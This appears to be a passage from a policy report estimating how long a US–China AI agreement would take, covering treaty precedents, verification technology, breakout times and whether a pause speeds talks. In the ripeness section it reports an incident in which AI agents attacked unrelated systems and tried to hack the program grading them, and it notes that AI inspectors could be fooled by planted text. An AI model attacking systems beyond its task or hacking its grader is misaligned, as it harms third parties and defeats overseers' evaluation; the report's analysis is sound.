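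Guest addressed part of this problem separately. He gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what to seek after a risk awareness moment, and a 70 percent chance that serious talks with China would then follow. The chance of reaching serious talks is therefore about 40 percent. If all such talks eventually succeeded and half of them finished within four years, the chance of a signed agreement four years after the risk awareness moment would be 20 percent. Applying Konken's failure rate as well would lower it to about 11 percent.

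Konken also finds that talks often lapse when a new leader takes office with different priorities. Four years of talks starting in December 2026 would outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The Geneva dialogue on AI has already lapsed once after a change of president.

Guest's classes also overlap. Every agreement in the class of great-power proposals also belongs to the general multilateral class, so half of the total weight rests on a single dataset, Simonelli's. Guest acknowledged that the overlap makes the range of past experience look narrower than it was.

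The different starting points matter more, since the chemical convention took over eleven years longer from the first proposal than from the start of formal talks. The two classes that start with a written proposal have the shortest means, although one would expect them to have the longest. The typical multilateral agreement probably requires much less of governments than the famous arms control treaties did, which is a reason to give those two classes less than half the weight when estimating a treaty that would limit a valuable technology and admit foreign inspectors.

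Negotiating times vary a lot around the average, even within one class of agreement. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years, while START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic weapons, took nine years of intermittent talks, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The terms also matter, since a time limit tends to shorten the bargaining.

The estimate of six months from signature to compliance is partly plausible. The superpowers observed the 1972 Interim Agreement from the day they signed it, but they could check it by satellite, without inspectors. Among the seven agreements compared above, only the limited test ban entered into force within six months, and it needed no inspectors either. Guest said he had not looked at how long verification systems usually take to set up.

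His four years also start only once leaders are alarmed, and it is doubtful that they are. The Center for American Progress reported that on 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not. If he meant it, the US government's first difficulty is distrust of China, and greater alarm about AI might not remove that distrust.

### More recent figures

Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the negotiating time, but Metaculus forecasters have estimated when the US and China might both join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*). In October 2024 they put the chance at 20 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 37 percent by 2040. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, so the chance of a binding cap should be lower.

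Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the United States and China reaching a deal in 2029. The group, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan barely addresses how the two governments would negotiate over which uses of computing power to permit. The 2029 date is therefore weak evidence of how long the talks would last.

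Some estimates also cover how long verification technology would take to develop. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the plan's monitoring equipment to take one to two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. They think engineers could design and test one type of secure processor for monitoring AI chips in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research. Engineers could do much of this work while diplomats negotiated, so the technology might add little to the total time if funding came early enough.

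In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two rivals could last before one of them had too much to gain from breaking it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed development later in the pause would catch up with the leader faster, leaving the leader less time to respond. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. Deterring violations therefore takes more monitoring as the pause continues, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries.

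In Gan's main example, the pause can be sustained for 18.9 months. Joint commitments to safety research extend this period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the pause cannot be sustained even at the start. These figures are illustrative, and different assumptions about computing power would change them a great deal. Still, all three periods are shorter than the median time from formal talks to signature in the seven historical cases, which was about 34 months. A pause meant to last until a treaty was signed might therefore need to limit the growth of computing power as well.

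### Comparing the estimate with the time left

A four-year estimate means little unless it is compared with the last date on which an agreement could still prevent the danger. That date may come well before anyone builds a catastrophic system. Even a rough comparison should use the whole range of possible negotiating times, not only the central figure.

Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a median of four years and a 90 percent interval of two to eight, it gives these chances of signing in time:

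| Years from alarm to deadline | Chance if serious talks begin and eventually succeed | Chance after including Guest's 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

If inspectors needed two years after signature to start work, a six-year deadline would leave four years for the talks, and the chance in the middle column would fall from 83 to 50 percent.

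Uncertainty about the deadline also matters, because comparing an average negotiation with an average deadline would make signing in time look much more likely than it is. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away, an average of six. The talks would almost certainly miss the earlier date, so the chance of signing in time is only about 52 percent, again assuming that serious talks begin and succeed.

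In one scenario, from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments take decisive action. If their leaders had become alarmed in December 2026, they would have had three to four years to reach an agreement. The chance of a signed agreement in that time is 10 to 20 percent, after including Guest's 40 percent. Allowing two more years for inspectors to start work would lower the chance to 2 percent at most. A later date for superintelligence would improve these odds considerably, and experts disagree widely about the date.

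Leaders may take the risk seriously only after an accident or a startling advance, and either could mean that more dangerous systems are close. Negotiators would then have less time than a forecast made today suggests. An earlier warning, from a system still far from catastrophic, would give them more time but might not frighten leaders enough to start serious talks.

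## Why AI talks might run faster or slower than the precedents

Past negotiating times help predict how long AI talks would take only if AI resembles the older technologies in the ways that made those talks fast or slow. Most of the debate over that resemblance concerns nuclear weapons, which supply most of the precedents.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike a single-purpose nuclear weapon. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, that companies rather than governments lead the field, and that AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the matter.

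Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of approaches that failed, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. These are good reasons to study the history, but its timetables can be applied to AI only if the cases are alike in whatever caused the delays.

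The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability and thinks the real competition is over industrial inputs. But the main proposals for an AI agreement would count one of those inputs, chips, rather than AI systems.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Her account contradicts some of the critics, who contrast AI with a nuclear industry in which everyone could tell the two apart. She also thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread. If she is right, nuclear negotiators already faced some of the difficulties that supposedly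 set AI apart, and the recorded negotiation times include any delay those difficulties caused.

### What could make AI talks faster

The United States and China could settle the core of an agreement between themselves, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the ability to build frontier models. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Miles Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, compared with nine nuclear powers.

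This makes new chips fairly easy to count. Existing chips are harder to count, because millions of AI chips are already in use and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them in 2024. A missing chip gives off no radiation and looks much like any other computer part. Every year without a register adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to trace.

Negotiators would also have draft texts to start from, such as the one by Scher and colleagues. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted any of these drafts, so they should save less time than drafts did in Moscow in 1963.

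AI could help diplomats translate proposals, compare versions and find contradictions. But in most of the precedents, drafting took little time once governments had agreed on the main points. AI would help most with texts like the long inspection annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

AI could do more for monitoring. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI inspectors", systems that would read a rival's confidential records, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then wipe their own memory. This could ease the old fear that inspectors are spies. However, the inspected government could plant text to fool the system, and the two governments would first have to agree on an AI model they both trusted.

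### What could make them slower

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, so their negotiators could make promises about state-owned facilities. Private companies own most frontier AI, so a government would need legal powers over them before it could make similar promises. The companies could also lobby for weak rules, and they have more at stake than the chemical industry had.

Some in the AI industry want help slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). Supporting research on such tools commits a company to much less than accepting a cap on its next model would.

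Governments are reluctant to accept broad limits on AI because it has civilian value. They would probably prefer narrow limits that stop only the most dangerous work, but these are harder to define and check. For example, Fist and colleagues think it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify a rule that permits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only when its purpose is to make a model safer, since the same method can make a model more capable. Enriched uranium also has peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can at least measure how enriched it is.

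An agreement may also be out of date before anyone signs it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who noted that nuclear weapons evolved over decades. Fist and colleagues cite data showing that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. The median precedent negotiation took 34 months from formal talks to signature. At that doubling rate, models would be completing tasks about 29 times as long by the end. Negotiators can give a technical body the power to change the limits later, but they would then have to bargain over who controls that body.

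### How long verification would take to build

AI differs most from the precedents in verification, and researchers have published the most estimates on it. The hardest part is checking what chips compute without exposing the models and data on them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites and that governments would use the same chips for secret work. They thought states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but that detailed rules on AI in weapons would still be difficult to verify after the five years.

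Their proposed check on a training run has several steps:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what data and code the chips used without revealing them.
2. The operator later takes the actual data and code to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment.
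4. They test whether the work followed the rules, and the other government sees only the result.

Inspectors would also need to know that the operator had declared all its work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a log of what its chips did and inspectors rerun a sample. The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

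Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets approved code run on private data and release only the answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Harack thinks the method is good enough to start with for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets because its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China.

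*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them, such as taps on the network cables. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These human layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. A cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

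| Method | Estimated time | Source | Ready if talks began in a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now | Scher and Thiergart | Yes, given access |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues | Yes |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues | Simple versions |
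| Chips that report their location by timed signals | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart | No |
| Tamper-proof processors added to chips | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart | No |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues | No |

The estimates for added devices range from months to five years partly because they describe different products. A simple network monitor is much easier to make than a sealed processor that can resist a foreign intelligence service. Features built into the chip take longest because manufacturers must design new chips, which must then replace a large share of the old ones.

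Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures, which cover both design and installation. They also assume a political effort on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The actual effort is far smaller. Fist and colleagues write that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post from August 2026, the head of the British engineering company Amodo estimates that the field has about 15 full-time engineers and has spent under £15 million so far. Amodo would profit from more funding, but a field this small is clearly not making the effort that the estimates assume, so the five years have hardly begun.

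Some verification equipment is at least being tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

### Inspectors inside the companies

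Choussat and Khoja think governments do not need to wait for any of this. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees and examine the hardware. Companies already keep detailed logs, so much of the work would be giving inspectors permission to read them. To look for hidden projects, governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the declared data centres.

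The obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that AI companies already lose secrets through espionage and when staff change jobs. That may be true, but a government that suspects theft does not usually respond by letting inspectors in. Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as spies, never offered more than three inspections a year and withdrew that offer in July 1963. Whole-lab inspection would be permanent and far more intrusive. It would save years of engineering but could easily add years of bargaining. It would be fast only if both governments were frightened enough to accept the loss of secrecy.

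This trade-off between technology and access probably affects the timetable more than any single estimate in the table. Human inspectors could start soon if governments let them in. Devices that protect secrets would take longer to build but would make access easier to grant. A sensible agreement might start with human inspectors and replace some of them with devices as the devices prove reliable.

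### How quickly a state could break out

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a government would need to build a forbidden weapon once it decided to. Brundage points out that the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if Iran changed course. For AI, he thinks some important changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months.

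The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Working together at half their theoretical speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass that limit in less than three hours and could complete a run 100 times that size in about twelve days. A government with that many chips could therefore break the rule on the day it expelled inspectors and have a far larger model within two weeks.

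Occasional visits would be little use against that, so the parties would want continuous monitoring or physical limits on the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups can still run existing models but cannot easily train a new one together. A group of 128 H100s would need about three months to reach the same limit alone. Restricting the connections would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to make sure nobody restored them.

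A short breakout time could also lengthen the talks, because negotiators would have to agree in advance what happens if a country ejects its inspectors, including whether others may cut off its chips or electricity. With Iran, negotiators could leave the response to a violation for later.

### Preparing before talks begin

Governments can do much of the technical work before they agree on anything. Fist and colleagues want the United States to set up a consortium with AI companies to develop verification tools, build test clusters and eventually run a fully verifiable data centre. They also propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. A good cluster for such tests might cost tens of millions of dollars, much less than a frontier data centre.

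The head of Amodo wants Britain to host joint experiments with other governments and companies in 2027. The proposal is based on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. That experiment helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with a treaty limiting underground tests, which they had signed in 1974. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

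Fist and colleagues acknowledge that other governments might distrust tools developed with the US government, but they consider speed more important. For a US–Chinese agreement, that approach could lose more time later than it saves. In 1959, American and Soviet scientists could not agree about seismic data that the Americans had gathered alone. Joint work would start more slowly but might prevent that kind of argument. Fist and colleagues do recommend using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

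The United States and China also each lack a body that can test AI models and has authority over national security, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in the subject, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Asia Society argues that each side needs counterparts who can define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. Creating such bodies could take a year or more, but either government could start without the other's consent.

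### Legal shortcuts and their costs

Once a text exists, governments have several ways to avoid a long wait for ratification.

An executive agreement would not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a US treaty requires. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles. A president acting alone could move faster, but would have to rely on existing law to restrain private companies. A successor could also abandon the deal more easily, so China might offer less in return.

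Provisional application lets a state start carrying out a treaty before it is formally in force. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the convention immediately, and inspectors arrived about two weeks before the convention became legally binding on Syria. However, a state can usually stop provisional application by giving notice. Iran began applying the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Provisional application also cannot give inspectors powers that domestic law denies them, so the United States might need a new statute before foreign inspectors could enter a private data centre.

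The United States and China could also begin with parallel national laws instead of a treaty. Each law could lapse if the other country broke its own limits, much as the 1992 American law would have let the United States resume nuclear testing if another country tested. Fist and colleagues think domestic enforcement may be possible today without new technology, because companies would face legal action if they disobeyed. But a law in only one country could put its companies at a disadvantage, and parallel laws would give neither government a right to inspect the other.

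The National Institute for Public Policy expects that American companies would more or less obey parallel laws, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It cites the Soviet record on arms control as a precedent, and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme gives some support to this comparison. Parallel laws would therefore work best for limits that each country can check from outside the other, such as a halt to building very large data centres.

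## Whether a pause speeds negotiation or removes the pressure to agree

Better inspection equipment and legal shortcuts save time only once governments want an agreement, and in many of the precedents governments took years to reach that point. A pause in AI development would give negotiators more time, but it could also reduce the fear of a dangerous race, which is one of the main reasons to negotiate. Which effect would be larger depends on what makes rivals negotiate seriously.

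### What makes a conflict ripe

The theory of ripeness comes from research on wars and on the mediators who tried to end them. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, sets two conditions for serious talks to begin. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither side can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful to both, though perhaps not equally. The second is a way out, which means each side must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one, even if nobody yet knows what the solution would be.

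Both conditions depend on what leaders believe. A deadlock has no effect until leaders recognize it, even if it is obvious to outsiders. A recent or approaching catastrophe can help persuade them, because it shows how much worse things could get.

El Salvador's civil war is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched the largest offensive of the war and entered the capital, but could not dislodge the government. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later wrote that the rebels learned they could not start a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned the army could not protect them. Serious talks then became possible.

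Game theorists would describe the change as a move from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by fighting on, whatever the other does. In chicken, named after drivers who steer at each other, each side would rather swerve than crash. AI companies still seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that a slowdown may be needed but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

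The rivalry between the United States and China barely meets either condition. Neither government appears to think it is stuck, since each can still hope to gain from more capable systems. In September, Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, which suggests that he saw no way out.

A frightening event could change this, but the largest so far has not. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have caused catastrophic damage, but he acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying Congress or the president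 for a pause only after an incident roughly ten times as severe.

### Objections to the theory

Several critics call ripeness theory circular, saying that a conflict is judged ripe or not by whether talks begin. Zartman answers that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing whether talks followed, by studying casualties, costs and leaders' statements that they cannot go on. He also treats ripeness as necessary for serious talks but not sufficient, so a ripe conflict can remain unsettled.

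This answers the logical complaint, but the theory is still hard to test. Much of the evidence comes from the memoirs of mediators, who wrote them knowing that their talks had succeeded. Zartman also sets aside talks that one side holds only to rest its army or please outsiders, so a defender of the theory can dismiss a case that doesn't fit as not serious. Diplomats can use the theory to decide what signs to look for in Washington and Beijing, but Zartman concedes that it can't predict when leaders will stop trying to break a deadlock and accept it.

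Another objection is that an attractive offer can bring parties together without pain. Zartman calls this a mutually enticing opportunity and finds few examples. They include the Madrid conference on the Middle East and perhaps some border disputes that neighbours set aside to develop an area jointly. He thinks offers matter more once talks have begun. Pain can start a negotiation, but a deal that rests on pain alone is likely to be unstable.

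Arms control and environmental diplomacy seem to supply more examples of governments being drawn into agreements by attractive offers than civil wars do. The Soviet Union joined the talks on the IAEA partly to share in the influence the agency would bring, and money and extra time to comply helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. None of these governments was in a hurting stalemate, a deadlock that harms both sides. For AI, the offer might include access to advanced chips or to the results of joint safety research. A pause would not make such an offer less attractive, so it would do less harm to negotiations that relied on offers than to those that relied on alarm.

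Zartman also admits that if pain makes parties negotiate, someone who wants talks may have to let the conflict get worse first. With AI, the danger might not alarm both governments until it was almost great enough to harm them beyond repair.

Pressure can even harden resistance. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American pressure seems to have made Iran less willing to negotiate, because its leaders wanted contrition from the United States and saw pressure as the opposite. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat might produce the stalemate Zartman describes, or it might persuade Chinese leaders that giving in would be humiliating.

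### Deadlines

People often reach agreement just before a deadline. In laboratory experiments published in 1988, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues gave pairs of people a few minutes to agree on how to divide a prize. Many pairs settled in the final seconds, and some ran out of time. A pause with a fixed end might similarly push negotiators to agree before it expires, with the same risk that they run out of time.

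Diplomats can usually move their deadlines, unlike participants in laboratory experiments. The governments negotiating with Iran renewed their interim deal twice, and Fearon found that trade negotiators largely ignored their own deadlines. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, George Mitchell, the American who chaired the talks, set a deadline of 9 April 1998, and the parties reached agreement the next day. Mitchell could credibly threaten to leave, and the governments had a referendum and elections planned. A deadline seems to work when the parties would lose something by missing it that they could not recover by agreeing to another date.

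### Ceasefires

A pause in AI development resembles a ceasefire because it stops the dangerous activity without settling the dispute. Ceasefires have not consistently helped or hindered peace talks.

The 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan had gone to war, shows that a pause in fighting may not lead to a settlement. Zartman uses it as an example of talks that stop the fighting but remain incomplete because negotiators never offer an attractive future. The two countries talked on and off for 26 years without settling, and Azerbaijan then took back much of the lost territory by force in 2020 and the rest in 2023. Cyprus has had no large-scale fighting since 1974 and also has no settlement. The political scientists Michael Greig and Paul Diehl found in 2005 that peacekeeping forces tended to make mediation and negotiation less frequent and less likely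 to succeed, though this may be partly because peacekeepers often go to the hardest conflicts.

In other cases, negotiations succeeded after a pause in fighting. The British and Irish governments would not admit Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), to the Northern Ireland talks without an IRA ceasefire. The IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997, and the agreement followed nine months later. In South Africa, the African National Congress suspended its armed struggle in August 1990, well before the main constitutional talks, which succeeded.

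Continued fighting does not guarantee quick results either. El Salvador's government and rebels fought through almost two years of talks before signing a peace agreement in January 1992. The Korean armistice also took two years of talks, during which many thousands of soldiers died.

In South Africa and Northern Ireland, a ceasefire removed some of the pain but left strong reasons to settle. South Africa still faced economic trouble and continuing political violence, and Sinn Féin could be excluded from the talks if the IRA resumed its campaign. The parties in Cyprus and Nagorno-Karabakh could tolerate the status quo for longer. An AI pause would be more likely to lead to a treaty if it also left both governments dissatisfied.

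### The pandemic agreement

The Covid-19 crisis receded while governments were negotiating the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement. The organization's members decided in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, to negotiate an agreement by May 2024. They received the first full draft in early 2023. The organization declared the Covid emergency over in May 2023, so governments did most of the detailed bargaining after the worst had passed.

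Governments missed their deadline for the WHO Pandemic Agreement and adopted it in May 2025, three years and five months after deciding to negotiate. They still had not settled the hardest question, which was what countries would get in return for supplying samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. Developing countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines, while countries with large drug industries were wary of binding terms. Governments left the details to an annex and allowed another year to write it. The agreement could not open for signature until they had adopted the annex.

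This fits the view that governments make fewer concessions once they are less afraid. However, rich and poor countries also disagreed about sharing vaccines at the height of the pandemic, and more than 190 states were trying to reach consensus. The United States left the talks in January 2025 because it had a new president. It is hard to say how much sooner the agreement would have come if the emergency had continued.

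Governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, but it required little of them. If fear lasts only a year or two, that may be long enough to agree on a notification rule but too short to negotiate a treaty that redistributes something valuable, as a cap on frontier AI would.

### The case for pausing first

A pause would keep AI technology from changing while diplomats negotiated, at least if it covered better algorithms as well as larger computers. The negotiators of the second SALT treaty did not have that advantage. Without a pause, each new AI model would give one side a reason to reopen what it had already agreed.

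A pause would also show good faith, at least if the country pausing gave something up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that it is serious. Under this plan, the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In Zartman's terms, the pause would make the stalemate less painful but strengthen the belief in a way out, a belief that Bessent's remark suggests is missing. Kennedy's promise in June 1963 not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests may have had a similar effect on Khrushchev.

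Without a pause, each government also has to worry that the other is stalling while it builds a stronger system. That worry makes both less willing to reveal what systems they have, which they will eventually have to do to agree on inspection.

The main benefit of a pause is more time to negotiate. Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence, without any slowdown, at perhaps early 2028. On that forecast, talks that began in December 2026 would have about 14 months. The seven precedents took a median of 34 months to reach signature and seven years to reach working verification. At that pace, negotiators would need a pause of about 20 months to sign an agreement before superintelligence arrived, and almost six years to have inspectors at work by then. Other forecasters expect superintelligence much later, which would make the necessary pause shorter or remove the need for one. But on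 a forecast like Jurkovic's, an agreement without a pause would have to be among the fastest in history.

### The case against

Opponents worry most that a pause would make delay easier to tolerate. In *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007), Zartman writes that once talks have begun, the pressure of the stalemate "needs to be maintained". A pause is meant to relieve that pressure. If the public stopped worrying about AI, leaders would have less to gain from a difficult compromise. Support for a full test ban weakened in a similar way after the 1963 treaty reduced fallout.

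One side may also prefer the pause to any treaty, and which side does would depend on the pause's terms. If the pause froze everything, the United States would keep its lead and might be in no hurry to negotiate it away. If the pause covered only the training of large models, China could use the time to build up its own chip industry, so that American export controls would matter less when the talks resumed. The side that gained could delay a treaty without openly rejecting it by asking for another technical study or another round on definitions, as supporters of the whaling moratorium did for decades.

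A third objection is that a pause might fail before it helped negotiations, as the 1958–1961 nuclear testing moratorium did. A government that expected the pause to end would prepare for that, and the best-prepared side would gain the most when it ended.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. The objection about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a pause that China joined and both countries could verify, though he doubts that such a pause is possible.

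### A worked example

A pause can change whether a government concedes or holds out. Suppose one side could secure a treaty by making a concession that it counts as a loss of 12 units, such as letting inspectors into its military data centres. If it holds out for six months, there is a 50 percent chance that the other side will give way and make the concession unnecessary. Holding out therefore reduces its expected loss from the concession by 0.5 × 12 = 6 units.

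While the race continues, the government loses 3 units to risk and expense each month without a treaty. Holding out for six months would mean losing 18 units for an expected gain of 6, so it concedes. If a pause cuts the monthly loss to 0.5 units, holding out for six months would mean losing only 3, so it holds out. Holding out breaks even at a monthly loss of 1 unit.

In the second case, the other government may well reason the same way. Each then waits for the other to concede, the 50 percent estimate proves too optimistic, and the talks drag on.

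But a pause can also mean that companies lose sales, investors lose money and governments give up capabilities they wanted. These losses bring back the pressure to agree, though one country may lose more than another. For example, country A might lose another 2 units a month and country B another 0.3.

| Situation | Monthly cost of delay | Cost over six months | Expected saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
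| Race continues | 3 | 18 | 6 | Concede |
| Pause with little cost | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | Hold out |
| Costly pause, country A | 2.5 | 15 | 6 | Concede |
| Costly pause, country B | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6 | Hold out |

Country A now makes the concession and B does not. The losses from the pause produce a treaty, but on B's terms, and A might foresee this and refuse to pause. It is not obvious whether the United States or China would be A. American companies have more frontier AI business to lose, while China would lose its chance to catch up.

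Fearon's model of bargaining gives a rough idea of how much a pause might lengthen the talks. In the earlier example of a deal that both states expect to last about five years, the average wait for an agreement was one year. If a pause did nothing but remove the harm of having no deal, the wait would rise to 15 months. If it also gave each state three-quarters of what it would get from the less favourable of the two possible deals, the wait would rise to five years. A pause that works well therefore delays a treaty more than one that works poorly, because the states have less to gain from the treaty.

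All of these numbers are invented, and the conclusion assumes that leaders believe the race is hurting them, which may not be true. If a government thinks that each month of racing brings it a net benefit, the race puts no pressure on it to agree, and it will hold out with or without a pause. That seems closer to the present position in Washington, and perhaps in Beijing. The objection that a pause removes pressure would become more serious after a scare that made both governments want a deal. They might then agree on a pause within weeks and lose interest in the treaty.

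### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals from within the AI industry in 2026 comes close to a pause of that length. The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories wanted the US government to help prepare the means of slowing down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier.

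The letter's approach therefore avoids the problem of complacency, since the race would continue while engineers and officials prepared. It also provides no extra time by itself. It would instead shorten the later stages, because governments with tested verification methods would need a shorter pause.

In September Amodei called for slower progress, which he distinguished from a halt to training. He hoped an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He wanted the time mainly for safety research, but also mentioned public deliberation.

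Two months later he suggested that American law require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help develop the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

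The effect on the overall timetable would be modest, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
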